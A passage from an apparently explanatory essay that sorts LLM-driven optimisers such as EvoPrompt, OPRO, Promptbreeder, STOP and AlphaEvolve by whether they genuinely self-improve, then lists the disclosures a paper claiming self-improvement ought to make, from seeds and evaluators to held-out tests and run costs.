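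EvoPrompt, OPRO and FunSearch optimise prompts or programs, and calling them self-improving only causes confusion. STOP and Hyperagents have a good claim to self-improvement because their evolved procedures did better than the original ones on new tasks, but the improvement is limited to the code around a fixed model. Promptbreeder could in principle improve itself too, since it can rewrite its mutation-prompts, but its experiments don't show that the rewritten ones are much better than the originals. EvoX falls between these two groups because its gains may have come from switching strategies rather than from having a model write them.

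AlphaEvolve is the hardest to classify. A typical run improves an unrelated program, but the kernel result improved the training of later models. In that case, it is more accurate to say that AlphaEvolve contributed to training its successors than that it improved itself.

### What a paper should disclose

A paper that claims self-improvement should first name what improved, such as the prompts, the search code or the weights. It should also give readers enough information to answer the other questions:

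1. The full human-written text, including seeds, templates, the skeleton, the evaluator and any instruction that the system can't change. If a model drafted some of it, the paper should print the request that produced the draft.
2. A list of what the system can and can't change during a run.
3. What people changed between runs, what result prompted each change, and how many runs they abandoned.
4. The ancestry of the winning prompt or program, so that readers can tell a copied seed from a similar text that arose independently.
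5. The four scores from the two-by-two test, with the number of runs and their spread.
6. A new evaluation of the winner on questions that played no part in selecting it.
7. For any claim that the system got better at improving, a comparison of the old and new procedures from the same starting point, on tasks that neither has seen.

Most of this takes little extra work. A search program can record each candidate's parents as it runs, and Promptbreeder already stores a history of its best prompts for one of its operators. The two-by-two test costs the most. Five runs in each of the four cells would cost $400 per problem at the $20 per run that Gideoni and colleagues allowed. If a search is too expensive to repeat 20 times, its designers can still publish the text and the ancestry, and state which cells they didn't test.
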